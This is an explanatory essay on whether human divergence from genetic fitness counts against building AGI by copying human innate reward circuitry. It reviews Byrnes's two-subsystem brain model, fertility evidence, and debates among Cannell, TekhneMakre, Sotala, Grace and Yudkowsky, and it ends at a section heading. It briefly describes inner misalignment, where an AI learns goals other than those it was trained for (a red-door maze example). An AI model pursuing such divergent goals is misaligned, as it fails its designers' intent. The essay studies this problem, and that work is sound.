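# Does humans' failure to maximize genetic fitness count against copying the source of human values?

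## Genetic fitness, innate rewards and learned values

In natural selection, genes that help their bearers survive and reproduce become more common over generations. This process shaped humans, but few people try to leave as many copies of their genes as possible, and many use birth control. People's wants come from their innate likes and dislikes, their experience and their surroundings. Researchers who study how to give artificial intelligence (AI) safe goals disagree about what follows from this.

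The disagreement concerns some researchers' proposal to build an AI with innate rewards similar to human ones, so that it comes to care about people in roughly the way that people care about each other. Critics reply that evolution selected for spreading genes but produced minds that pursue other things, so anyone who relies on a similar process should expect a similar failure. Defenders answer that the goal is an AI with human values, not one that spreads genes, and the human process does produce human values. The criticism fits into a wider case for pessimism. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI ruin* that training alone cannot reliably give a powerful AI the goals its makers intend.

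Both sides use the words "objectives" and "values", which can refer to what selection favoured, what the brain rewards, or what a person ends up caring about.

### From fitness to a fondness for cake

*Genetic fitness* is how well a gene, or the organism that carries it, does at leaving copies in later generations. *Inclusive fitness* also counts the copies that an organism spreads by helping its relatives, weighted by how closely related they are. Full siblings have a weight of one half, so help that lets a sister raise two extra children counts as much as one extra child of one's own. Fitness describes outcomes, so an organism such as a bacterium can have it without wanting anything. Selection doesn't want anything either, and saying that it "aims" at fitness is shorthand for saying that gene variants which raised fitness became more common.

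*Innate reward circuitry* means the genetically specified brain systems that make some things, such as sweetness, pain or another person's approval, feel good or bad before any learning. *Learned values* are what a person comes to care about through experience, such as particular people, projects and principles. The *learning process* that links the two is how the brain changes in response to experience.

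Children don't have to be taught to like sweetness. For their distant ancestors, a sweet taste usually meant ripe fruit or some other food rich in energy, and energy helped them survive and raise children. Sweetness was therefore a *proxy*, something pursued in place of a goal because the two went together in the past. A child might spend her Sundays with her grandmother, who bakes a lemon cake, and thirty years later prefer that cake to sweeter ones and know the recipe. No gene specifies lemon cake or this grandmother. She became fond of the cake through learning, which was guided by her innate rewards for sweetness, warmth, company and affection.

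Meanwhile, the shops around her sell more sugar than her ancestors could have gathered, and eating it freely may make a person ill. This is a *distribution shift*, a change in circumstances after learning or selection that means old correlations may no longer hold.

A little notation helps to keep the parts of this story separate.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| F | Genetic fitness, the criterion of selection | Gene copies in later generations, which energy-rich food helped to produce |
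| R | Innate rewards | Sweetness, warmth and affection feel good |
| L | The learning process | Changes in the brain that tie the cake and the kitchen to those feelings |
| E | The environment in which a person learns | The Sundays, the grandmother, a culture that bakes |
| V | Learned values | A fondness for that cake and for the woman who made it |

The story then has two steps:

1. Selection on F → R and L
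2. R and L, in E → V

The first step happened to a population over many generations, while the second happens anew in each person's life and takes years. Writing the second step as a function, V = g(R, L, E), shows that a change in any of the three inputs may change the resulting values. R, L and E together are the *value generator*. The first step is harder to write as a function because its outcome depended not only on F but also on which mutations happened to arise and on the surroundings in which ancestral people lived. Rewards that raised fitness in those surroundings may not necessarily raise it elsewhere.

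The *fitness-to-values gap* is the difference between what selection favoured (F) and what humans value (V). The *reward-to-values gap* is the difference between what triggers innate reward (R) and what a person comes to value (V). Suppose that the woman, now old, wants her adopted granddaughter to keep baking the cake after the woman dies. This wish shows both gaps. It does little or nothing for F, because the girl has inherited no genes from her, and it concerns a time when R can no longer reward her for anything.

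A learned value can closely match an innate reward and still be bad for genetic fitness. For example, a man who eats sweets purely for the taste values what his innate reward system rewards, but in a modern sweet shop that value may be bad for his fitness.

### A learning part and a steering part

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, has a detailed account of how the second step might work in the brain. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems* (2026) divides the brain into regions that learn from scratch and regions that don't. Those that do form what he calls the Learning Subsystem, which takes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are useless to the organism early in life and gradually become useful through experience. The rest, which he calls the Steering Subsystem,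 consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its workings come from the genome. It produces some reactions by itself, such as goosebumps in the cold, and it sends out signals, including rewards, that determine what the Learning Subsystem learns to do.

In the notation above, R belongs to the steering part and L to the learning part. Byrnes compares squirrels with humans to show how much depends on R. Their cortices run broadly similar learning algorithms, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to seek social standing. He attributes this difference mostly to the different rewards their brainstems produce.

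The division also explains why innate rewards have to be crude. A mouse flees when a dark shape expands in the upper part of its field of view, because such a shape is often a diving bird. Byrnes argues that the genes for this reaction cannot use the visual cortex, because the visual cortex learns its patterns from experience and the genome does not fix in advance which neurons will come to represent a bird. The reaction depends instead on a second, innate visual system in the brainstem. For the same reason, nothing in the human steering part represents debt, popularity, soy sauce or a grandmother's lemon cake.

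Byrnes proposes that a thought about the cake can become attractive because the learning part contains circuits that learn to predict what the steering part is about to do. He calls these circuits Thought Assessors. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, such a circuit begins with inputs from many neurons. Inputs that help it predict a given steering signal stay connected, and the rest weaken. When the child tastes the cake, the steering part issues a reward, and the circuit comes to rely on whatever neural activity reliably came first, perhaps the smell of lemon or the sight of the tin. After enough Sundays, just the idea of visiting her grandmother sets off the prediction, and a plan that contains the idea becomes appealing. The essay's own example is a scientist who feels shame after making a mistake in front of a colleague he admires, although his steering part has no representation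 of "colleague" or "scientist".

All this is a hypothesis. The Asterisk essay is sympathetic to it but says that its details are far from validated and that a proper test might need very large brain-mapping projects. But the two-step chain does not depend on it, since one could reject Thought Assessors and still hold that innate rewards, learning and surroundings jointly produce what people value.

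### Three terms from machine learning

*Reinforcement learning* trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that the kinds of action that brought high rewards become more likely. Byrnes holds that the brain runs a "model-based" version, meaning that it also learns a model of the world and uses it to judge plans before acting on them.

The *reward function* is the rule that computes the reward. For a chess program, it might return 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The same learning algorithm can master Go if it is given a different reward function and a Go board as input. On Byrnes's account, R is the reward function in humans, and it gives a high score to eating when hungry and a low score to pain.

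*Inner misalignment* occurs when an optimizing process produces an agent whose goals differ from the criterion the process selected for. The explainer *Inner Alignment* illustrates this with an admittedly contrived example, in which programmers select for finding the shortest path through a maze but get a program that looks for the shortest path to the next red door. If red doors line the best route in every training maze, the programmers can't tell the difference from the scores.

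People use "inner alignment" in two ways, as Byrnes warns in *The technical alignment problem* (2026), the tenth post of his series. *Risks From Learned Optimization* (2019) introduced the term for cases where an outer search process builds a whole agent, as evolution built humans, so the comparison is between F and V. Byrnes reuses it for what happens within one lifetime. In his sense, an AI is inner-aligned if it has learned to find plans attractive to the degree that its reward function would in fact reward them, which makes the comparison one between R and V. (In the same usage, *outer* alignment is the match between the reward function and what the designer intended.) The sentence "humans are a case of inner misalignment" can therefore refer to a gap between F and V or between R and V, and evidence for one gap is not automatically evidence for the other.

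### The proposal to copy the generator

Byrnes states the proposal in the series' twelfth post, *Two paths forward* (2026). It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. In most plans for a safe AGI, the designers choose a goal, such as "do whatever I ask you to do", and then look for a way to make the AI pursue it. Byrnes calls this the "controlled AGI" path. On the other path, "social-instinct AGI", researchers would first work out how the human steering part generates social and moral feeling. They would then write what they found, presumably with some changes, into the AI's reward function and let the AI learn. Byrnes sums this up as an equation in which suitable innate social instincts plus suitable life experience equals an AGI with prosocial goals and values.

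In symbols, the designers supply an R and an L similar to the human ones, choose what they can of E, and expect something close to V without ever writing V down. Their confidence in the AI would come from knowing how its goals were formed, though they might not know in advance what those goals would be in detail.

E and R both matter. Byrnes points out that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth in loving human families, and that the stories often end in severe injuries, so a human E without a human R does not yield human values. But people who grow up in very different cultures reach systematically different ideas of a good life, so R alone does not determine people's values.

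A copy of the generator can be *exact*, *approximate* (with unintended imperfections) or *edited* (with deliberate changes). Byrnes wants an edited copy and expects it to have some unintended imperfections too. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he rejects slavish copying, partly because an AI would not grow up in a human body at human speed and partly because some human drives, such as bloodlust, are better left out. His proposal also assumes a "brain-like" AGI that learns continually by model-based reinforcement learning and has a slot in its source code for a reward function. He thinks large language models are a different class of algorithm and get most of their abilities from imitating human text. If AGI is built from language models instead, as many researchers expect, his model of the brain may have little bearing on how to make it safe.

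The appeal of copying the source of human values is easiest to see if one thinks that those values are too complicated to specify. Any written list of what people care about will leave things out, and an AI that pursues the list single-mindedly may sacrifice whatever is missing. Describing the goal in ordinary language isn't enough either, because an AI can understand what its designers meant without adopting it as a goal. Byrnes admits that he has no method for giving a brain-like AGI a complicated goal that exists only as a verbal description, such as what better-informed, idealized humans would wish for. The simpler goals he thinks he might be able to install are concrete concepts, things that an immediate signal can check, and things tied to people's feelings, as human social instincts are.

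Innate rewards look like targets of that simpler sort. Learned values depend on billions or trillions of adjustable connections in the learning part of the brain, and these connections differ from person to person. R has to fit into the genome, alongside the instructions for the rest of the body, and it occupies a small fraction of the brain. Copying R would be a way to specify what produces learned values when we can't describe the values themselves.

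Even if R is much smaller than V, there is evidence to suggest that it is intricate. The Asterisk essay cites a 2023 study in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types lie in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if the genome puts most of its species-specific detail into the steering part. According to the essay, Byrnes expects perhaps hundreds or thousands of different steering signals, each with its own Thought Assessor. He doubts that anyone will recover all of the relevant circuitry. In *Two paths forward* he suggests that a realistic hope may be to understand the 20 percent of it that accounts for 80 percent of human social behaviour.

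Even with a complete description of R, an AI's designers would still have to work out g, the function that turns rewards, learning and surroundings into values. They wouldn't need a theory of g if the AI matched humans in every respect, because they could look at how people turn out. Byrnes thinks no AI will match humans that closely, so designers would have to understand how innate drives and experience combine to form moral intuitions. He likens that understanding to a textbook that nobody has written yet.

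## In what sense humans fail to maximize their fitness

The case against copying the value generator usually starts from the statement that humans fail to maximize their genetic fitness. People who argue over this statement often have different things in mind, because it could deny any of these claims:

1. People have fitness as an explicit goal.
2. People's behaviour today maximizes their fitness.
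3. Their ancestors' behaviour came close to maximizing it.
4. The human species has done well as measured by fitness.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, an organism with no goals may behave in the way that maximizes its fitness, and a species can become very numerous even though many of its members deliberately avoid reproducing.

### Wanting children and wanting fitness

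Few people, if any, have fitness as their only goal. Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, asks us to imagine an offer to replace our enjoyment of art and beautiful scenery with a mental module that serves our fitness better. If the enjoyment once led people to settle in safe places with plenty of food, for instance, the module would find such places by calculation. If losing the enjoyment made someone less attractive to mates, the offer would include just enough extra attractiveness to make up for it. A person who cared only about fitness would accept, but Soares would refuse and expects that most of us would too. In a harsher version, the person dies and their atoms become a machine that spreads their genes as effectively as those atoms can, which would be close to the best offer imaginable for a pure fitness maximizer.

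These cases show that people want things other than fitness, but not whether they also want fitness. Many people badly want children. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* points out that contraception lets people have sex without becoming parents, but many stop using it because they find raising children meaningful. Some go through in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize eggs outside the body. The pleasure of sex can't explain why anyone would choose IVF. Gulf News' *Global fertility crisis* describes a United Nations Population Fund survey of 14,000 people in 14 countries, in which most people thought two or three children ideal. Nearly one in five expected to have fewer than they wanted, or none.

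But wanting children is different from wanting to spread one's genes. In *A lot of people want kids*, on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with some other molecular machinery. The child becomes immune to every illness and lives a longer, healthier life, with the same personality and no harmful side effects. They expect that many parents would be thrilled, and that almost everyone would eventually want the treatment for their children if it were cheap and reliable. The treated children would carry none of their parents' genes, so a parent who chose it would be giving up genetic fitness for the sake of the child.

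The thought experiment relies on a guess about what parents would do, but the guess seems reasonable. Parents already accept many strange medical procedures for a sick child, and few would say they love the child's genome. Still, some people may care about genes a little. A couple who choose IVF with their own eggs and sperm over adoption may want a genetic tie to the child, though they might instead want to experience pregnancy or see a family resemblance. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a handful of people may deeply want to propagate their genes. They suspect that others who seem to want this are really competing with rivals, and would compete over DNA-free children if those became the norm.

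They also ran some informal polls, reported on another page of the website, *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*. The main poll asked people to imagine a "shady superbeing" that offers, for one dollar, to have a million children born around the world next year each carry one of the payer's chromosomes. The parents have agreed to this, and the children will never know the payer. Of more than 1,500 people who answered, about 51 percent said yes. At a price of $10,000, only 30 percent did. In a similar poll about having a thousand children whom one would never know, 57 percent said yes.

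The million chromosomes would match a parent's genetic contribution to about 43,478 children, because a child gets 23 chromosomes from each parent. Yudkowsky and Soares put the equivalent at about 21,739 children because they divide by 46, the number of chromosomes a person has, which gives the number of complete genomes. On either figure, the offer is far better for fitness than anything available to an ancestral human.

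They advise against taking the polls too seriously. Some people may have refused because they didn't trust the superbeing, and some may have accepted because they thought their genes would make other people's children healthier. The respondents were also Yudkowsky's Twitter followers, who are not a representative sample of humanity. The effect of the price is perhaps more informative than the even split. Ten thousand dollars is a small part of the cost of raising one child, so anybody who put fitness first should have found it cheap. The polls are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the fact that people rarely describe their lives in terms of gene copies.

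### Fertility today

Maximizing fitness means leaving as many copies of one's genes as one's circumstances allow. A person could do this without having it as a goal, if what they did want happened to lead to it. Childlessness alone doesn't prove that someone has failed to maximize fitness. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a 2023 dialogue between the AI writer Jacob Cannell and a critic who uses the name TekhneMakre, Cannell points out that in many species only a small fraction of individuals ever reproduce. TekhneMakre suggests that a better test is whether a person would have reproduced more if they had been trying to, and thinks the answer is obviously yes for many people today.

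Birth rates suggest that he is right. According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, women now have an average of 2.25 children, down from 3.31 in 1990. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself, not counting migration. N-IUSSP's *Did you know?*, a summary of United Nations data, puts 131 of 237 countries and areas, with 68 percent of the world's people, below that level in 2024. Actual fertility may be lower than the United Nations estimates. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes a study in which the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick adjusted those estimates for recent birth registrations. They calculate that global fertility in 2026 is at most 2.19, against a United Nations estimate of 2.23. They also put the global replacement rate at about 2.20 rather than 2.1,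 so by their estimates the world has just dropped below it, though they admit that the difference is small enough to be measurement error.

The replacement rate matters for whether a population shrinks, but it doesn't measure whether people maximize their fitness. A woman with three children is above it but may still have been able to raise six. Sperm donation shows more directly the opportunities people pass up. A commenter on *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* observes that a man can have hundreds of children through a British clinic or informal donation, at little expense beyond travel. Most men have one or two. The commenter puts the missed gain at over 10,000 percent. By comparison, the strongest selective sweeps geneticists have found in human evolution favoured the ability to digest milk in adulthood, which gave an advantage of roughly 5 percent. A man could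 also increase his inclusive fitness by persuading his brother to donate. A niece or nephew shares half as much of his DNA as his own child does, so each of the brother's donor children would count as half a child.

Men aren't competing to donate sperm. Yudkowsky and Soares note that sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors, whereas people compete fiercely for places at prestigious universities. Demand for donor sperm is limited, so if a million men in London volunteered tomorrow, most of them would father nobody, but that would only be an objection if men were already competing for the places. The few men who donate on a huge scale, and the fertility doctors who have secretly used their own sperm, show that the opportunity is real.

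A more serious objection to drawing conclusions from low birth rates is that parents with fewer children can spend more time and money on each of them, which might produce more grandchildren in the end. Biologists call this the trade-off between the quantity and quality of offspring, where "quality" means a child's own prospects of surviving and reproducing. For a family of three children to produce more grandchildren than a family of six, each of the three would need to have, on average, more than twice as many children as each of the six. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* notes that many evolutionary demographers have argued that modern low fertility could be adaptive in this way, if the economic rewards for investing in children are large enough.

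Two large studies tested this idea and found that small families did not increase fitness. In *Does Observed Fertility Maximize Fitness among New Mexican Men?* (1995), the anthropologists Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and two colleagues used data on 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, to test whether men's low fertility maximized their number of grandchildren. Men from smaller families got more education and earned more, but they did not have enough extra children to make up for having fewer siblings.

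An advantage in wealth might take more than two generations to become an advantage in descendants, so counting grandchildren could miss it. In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness in a modern post-industrial society*, Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson (2012) studied about 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, along with their descendants. Low fertility predicted greater socioeconomic success for descendants across four generations, with the largest benefit in families that were already well off, but it did not predict greater reproductive success.

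Both studies are observational, so parents who had large families may have differed from other parents in ways that also affected their children's fertility, such as passing on a religion that encourages large families. Having fewer children could also lead to more descendants after more than four generations, if inherited wealth protected the family line through a famine or war. But no one has shown that this happens, and the gain would have to make up for all the descendants the family had gone without in the meantime.

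Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, explain low fertility as the result of an evolved psychology of parental investment operating in an economy it did not evolve in. In their account, modern jobs reward long education, so parents invest heavily in a few children and young adults put off starting a family. Some wait so long that they have fewer children than they wanted. Effective birth control prevents most families from having more than they wanted, so larger families no longer offset these shortfalls. Another explanation, which *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* calls adaptive lag, puts more weight on contraception, which separates sex from reproduction faster than selection can respond. Both explanations treat low fertility as bad for fitness.

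Before studies like these, researchers had mostly assumed the conclusion, and they seem to have been right. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* reports that behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour serves fitness, assumed from low birth rates and widespread childlessness that people in industrial countries were unlikely to be maximizing their fitness. This may be part of why they studied these countries less than small-scale societies.

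### How close ancestral people came

Modern people are far from maximizing fitness, though their ancestors did well by it. The standard explanation comes from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, who argued that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximize fitness. An *adaptation* is an inherited mechanism that spread because it helped earlier generations survive and reproduce. To execute it is to do what the mechanism produces when triggered, whether or not this still helps. The liking for sweetness is an adaptation, and a person who eats a third slice of cake is executing it.

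In a stable environment it is hard to tell an adaptation executor from a fitness maximizer, because both will eat ripe fruit and look after their children. If the environment changed, a fitness maximizer would lose interest in sugar as soon as it became harmful and would seek to donate to sperm banks once they existed, while an adaptation executor would keep responding to the old triggers. Before the 1980s biologists often modelled animals as if they were trying to maximize inclusive fitness, and these models worked quite well in areas such as foraging and mate choice. Few of the biologists using them thought that an animal's brain represented fitness.

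So ancestral people could have come close to maximizing fitness without ever wanting to, and there is some evidence that they did. Kaplan and colleagues describe how this might have worked among hunter-gatherers, whose way of life accounts for more than two million years of human evolution. (Farming is about 10,000 years old, and the urban wage economy about 150.) Hormones adjust a woman's fertility to how long she breastfeeds and how well she eats. Where food is the only form of wealth, a family that gets more of it can have children closer together, and a family in hard times will space them further apart, without anyone planning it. This hormonal system doesn't respond to money, land or a university degree, so the link between wealth and fertility broke when wealth started to take those forms.

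Studies of small-scale societies mostly fit this picture. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* reviews anthropological work in which wealthier and higher-status people often had more children, especially where researchers measured wealth as food energy. It adds that the pattern is far from universal, since other studies find no relationship or a negative one, particularly in populations with closer ties to markets.

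A link between wealth and births doesn't show that people were having the best number of children for their circumstances, though we would expect such a link if behaviour tracked fitness. Having as many children as possible is not necessarily best. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* looks at Finnish families in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before modern healthcare or contraception. Local clergymen were legally required to record births and deaths, so researchers can count a woman's grandchildren as well as her children. The study reports evidence of a trade-off between how many children a woman had and how well those children did. For example, a woman who had five children might have left more descendants than one who had nine.

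Our ancestors can be said to have come close to maximizing their fitness only in a loose sense. Natural selection can only act on the variants that happen to arise, and no one knows how many descendants our ancestors would have left if they had behaved differently. Living hunter-gatherers are also an imperfect guide to people who lived 100,000 years ago. The evidence does support the claim that what people wanted used to be correlated with fitness much more reliably than it is now.

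### The success of the species

Cannell thinks that this discussion of individuals misses the point. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human evolution is an example of success. If a typical great ape species scores 1, he says, humans score more than 10,000. Global Issues' *Growing or shrinking?* (2024) gives a world population of nearly 8.2 billion, so his ratio implies that the typical ape species has fewer than 820,000 members. He adds that we could have found ruins all over the planet from earlier species whose intelligence had led them to stop reproducing, but we have found none.

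On this view it doesn't matter that evolution left people without a conscious desire for fitness, or that some of them use condoms. Cannell accuses his opponents of criticizing one detail of a design that works. He thinks a brain that explicitly calculated its fitness would have been a bad design anyway, because brains can only compute so much. He also thinks we have some deeper drive to procreate, citing the concern of old noble families with bloodlines. If too many people ever did stop having children, genes that increase the desire for children would become more common.

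His critics' first reply is that he chose the wrong measure. According to TekhneMakre, selection favours genes that increase their relative frequency in the population, whether or not their total number of copies grows. In TekhneMakre's example, gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than others do, but each copy makes everyone in the species reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the reverse, harming its carriers and helping the species. A will spread until everyone has it, even if the species goes extinct, and B will disappear.

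It may help to put numbers on this. Take 1,000 organisms that reproduce asexually, half of which carry A. Suppose that carriers leave an average of 0.99 surviving offspring and the rest leave 0.90. The next generation then has 495 carriers and 450 others. A's share has risen from 50 to about 52.4 percent, although both the population and the number of copies of A have fallen. A simple form of the Price equation, a standard formula in evolutionary theory, gives the same result:

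Δp = Cov(w, p) / w̄

Here *w* is an organism's number of surviving offspring, w̄ is its average, and *p* is 1 for organisms that carry the gene and 0 for those that don't. The covariance is 0.0225 and the average is 0.945, so A's share rises by about 0.024. The total number of offspring doesn't affect this change. If every organism had half as many, the covariance and the average would both halve, and A's share would rise by the same amount.

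Cannell replies that selection also operates between larger groups. A gene like A can spread so far that it destroys the population carrying it, and organisms have evolved defences against some genes that copy themselves at the expense of the rest. TekhneMakre accepts that some selection happens between species but thinks most of the selection that shaped humans took place within the gene pool. He also grants that selection comes closer to favouring total numbers while a species has room to expand, but this doesn't usually last long, because the species fills its niche.

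TekhneMakre seems to be right about what selection favours, but this doesn't refute Cannell's claim about the species. The shares of rival genes in a population always add up to 100 percent, so relative frequency can't measure how well the population as a whole is doing. That requires something like a head count, and by that measure humans have done extremely well so far. But a head count doesn't show what the members of a species are trying to achieve. One commenter on Cannell's post proposes total body mass as the measure of success and notes that cattle then come out ahead of humans, but cattle are numerous because people like beef and milk.

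In his second reply in the dialogue, TekhneMakre similarly argues that people developed technology for reasons of their own, and that population growth was a side effect of the power it gave them. Farming and medicine kept more children alive, which people wanted and which also increased the number of gene copies. He says that to find out what people want, one should look at what they do when they no longer have to settle for whatever is useful as a means. If parents would accept the treatment in the example of the DNA-free children, the human gene count could fall to zero while people were healthier, happier and more numerous than ever. TekhneMakre hopes to end the era in which life depends on copying DNA.

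Cannell thinks it is circular to count a failure that hasn't happened yet. He would have a point if the only evidence were a prediction that humanity will one day abandon its genes, but TekhneMakre can cite what people already say and do, including their use of contraception and lack of interest in sperm donation. Population forecasts are also some evidence. Global Issues reports the United Nations projection that the population will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about nine billion in around 2056. Growth seems likely to stop even though people will have more resources for raising children than ever before.

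Cannell's expectation that selection will correct this could still be right. Groups with high birth rates will make up a growing share of the population, and if the difference is partly genetic, the desire for children may get stronger over many generations. The correction would have to outpace cultural and technological change, which has been much faster than genetic change for the last few centuries. We can infer from the missing ruins only that no earlier species on Earth left traces of a technological civilization. Humans are the only species known to have reached this stage, and as Cannell acknowledges, we wouldn't be here to discuss it if our ancestors had died out on the way.

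### Whether selection has a target

By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre still thought that humans pursue something different from what selection favoured, but he no longer thought it made sense to call them "misaligned with evolution", because evolution doesn't plan ahead and isn't the sort of thing that has goals. Two other writers have developed this kind of doubt into objections to the whole comparison.

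Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI safety, argues that fitness measures how strongly selection acts on a trait, so it is a mistake to treat it as a target that selection was steering towards. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013), a theoretical paper, supports this by arguing that four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, can each be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. According to the paper, this is why the basic theory of evolution can be stated without mentioning fitness.

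Sotala gives the example of a species of bacteria that can make a toxin and an antidote to protect itself. Selection favours making the toxin when neighbouring bacteria are vulnerable, because it kills competitors, but favours bacteria that don't make it when the neighbours are all immune, because it then wastes energy. Selection therefore seems to push the bacteria first one way and then the other. Many human traits also use energy, so selection may have pushed them back and forth as well. If what selection favours keeps changing, a change in human behaviour needn't mean that humans have departed from some original purpose.

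A commenter answers with AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself. A crude tactic may work well early in training, then stop working once opponents have learned to defend against it, but the training favours winning throughout. In the same way, one could say, selection always favours reproduction, and only the means change. Sotala thinks the two cases differ because AlphaGo's training pushed the program towards a single result, a winning board, whereas selection gave humans a mixture of motives, some closely tied to reproduction (such as wanting children) and others only distantly (such as wanting to make art). He compares the bacteria to a Go program that is rewarded for winning until it wins consistently, and then for losing.

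Sotala is right that selection never favoured one fixed list of traits. Some common versions of the argument are therefore sloppy, especially those that describe fitness as if it were a goal someone had written down. But neither his commenter nor TekhneMakre needs such a list. They need only the claim that selection among ancestral humans favoured gene variants that became more common, and that the resulting people mostly pursue other things. Selection can favour whatever raises a variant's relative frequency, even though the traits that do so vary from place to place. Sotala agrees that drives can have different consequences after a distribution shift. He objects mainly to the stronger claim that the human record shows an agent's behaviour turning sharply against what it was originally selected for, which matters for the later argument about AI.

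Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, thinks that natural selection in the widest sense favours whatever tends to exist, which is much broader than the spread of genes. Examples include genes that build good survivors, catchy ideas, useful tools that people copy, and rocks that have come to rest at the bottom of a mountain. By this standard humans may be doing very well. We don't have as many children as we could, but we have a decent chance of lasting for a very long time and perhaps of settling other galaxies. Grace finds this surprising, given that our urges came from a process that fitted them to the conditions of 200,000 years ago. She adds that we also have a large chance of destroying ourselves.

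Several of her readers think she has changed the subject. One objects that selection within a population can favour individuals who are driving the whole group to extinction, as gene A does in the example above, and that nothing in the Price equation rewards total existence. Another says that "whatever persists" is too broad to be useful. A burnt-out universe would be extremely persistent, so by this standard almost any process would count as a success. TekhneMakre makes a related complaint against Cannell, that one can always look at the result of a search and declare that the search was for that result all along, in which case no search can fail.

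One can also accept Grace's measure but question what follows from it. Survival and access to resources are useful for nearly any goal, so we should expect intelligent creatures to seek them whatever else they want. A person needs to stay alive whether they want to write symphonies or conquer their neighbours. If humanity does spread across the galaxy, that will therefore be little evidence that people inherited a desire for existence as such.

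Grace's argument does bring out one real ambiguity in the case of the DNA-free children. Until now, every gene that selection has favoured has been made of DNA or its chemical relative RNA. This history fits both the rule "spread genes made of nucleic acid" and the rule "spread hereditary patterns made of anything". If future people replace their DNA with something more durable and pass that on, they will fail by the first rule and may succeed by the second. Another of Grace's readers points out that nothing in the history makes either rule the correct one. It would therefore be a mistake to say that the parents in Yudkowsky and Soares's example have broken the true rule. They would have agreed to the treatment because they wanted their children to be healthy.

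## Why natural selection built drives instead of a desire for fitness

Natural selection favoured the spread of genes, but it did not produce minds that want to spread their genes and plan how to do so. Yudkowsky asks why in *Thou Art Godshatter*, an early essay on the question. He writes that such creatures would have sex only to reproduce, and would eat because they had worked out that reproduction requires food. Women past childbearing age would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once they were too sick to be worth feeding.

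Creatures that had a desire for fitness instead of drives would eat even without hunger, as long as they knew that those who starve leave no descendants. They wouldn't need a drive to be curious either, as long as they knew that curious people tend to leave more descendants. So such a mind seems possible in principle.

Yudkowsky's explanation for why humans lack a desire for fitness is mostly historical. Brains that learned from rewards existed for millions of years before any brain could reason about the distant future. An animal that eats fruit in autumn may store fat, survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. Early brains couldn't follow this chain, but they didn't need to if fruit tasted good. When human ancestors became able to make long plans, they planned how to get the things that already felt good. This took a fairly small change to the brain, while replacing all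 the old rewards with one desire, plus the knowledge needed to satisfy it, would have taken a complete redesign. Selection works through small changes to existing brains and can't rewrite the whole system at once as a programmer can.

### Obstacles to wanting fitness

Nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and the concept is subtle. Yudkowsky points out that people share about 95 percent of their genes with chimpanzees, yet a sister counts as only one half, because only genetic variation within a population matters. To act on the concept, a person would also have to know a lot about what causes reproductive success, and biologists worked out much of that only in the last hundred years.

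But a person can want something close to fitness without having heard of genes. Our ancestors knew what grandchildren were and could count them, and the number of surviving grandchildren is a far better stand-in for fitness than sweetness or status. If ignorance of genes were the main obstacle, people should have evolved to plan for grandchildren above all else. Many people would rather have two or three grandchildren than none, but few would be happier still with a hundred. On an ordinary day, comfort, curiosity and the good opinion of friends influence what most people do more than the prospect of grandchildren does. Selection may well have given people some desire for grandchildren, but other desires often outweigh it, and something besides ignorance of genes must explain why.

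One likely cause is that people have too few grandchildren, too late in life, to learn much from them about which behaviors increase fitness. Suppose eating a certain plant raises a child's chance of surviving from 50 to 55 percent. By a standard statistical formula, a mother would need to compare more than 1,500 children who ate the plant with as many who didn't to have a good chance of noticing the difference. She may have eight children, and will wait decades to find out how many grandchildren they give her. But a gene variant that makes mothers like the plant's taste can have thousands of carriers over many generations, so even a small advantage can make it common. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, credit a version of this argument to the economist Arthur Robson. In his model, people who value only descendants learn poorly from experience because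 their samples are too small, and valuing intermediate things such as certain nutrients reduces this problem.

Calculating fitness also takes time and brainpower. To decide whether to share meat with a neighbour, a pure fitness maximizer would have to estimate how the gift might affect their family's survival years later, while someone who likes the neighbour can decide at once. A larger brain could calculate more, but Samuelson and Swinkels note that human brains already use an unusual amount of energy, that babies' large heads make childbirth dangerous, and that children take a long time to mature.

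Samuelson and Swinkels think innate knowledge of how choices affect fitness would be much harder to evolve than a preference. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection will favour whichever strength of liking best serves fitness, however complicated the effects of carrots on the body. Innate knowledge of vitamin A and its effects would require many more mutations to fit together. Samuelson and Swinkels add that a basic grammar, which people may partly know from birth, would fit into a couple of dozen pages, but a summary of what we know about nutrition would run to thousands.

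### Whether genes can refer to learned concepts

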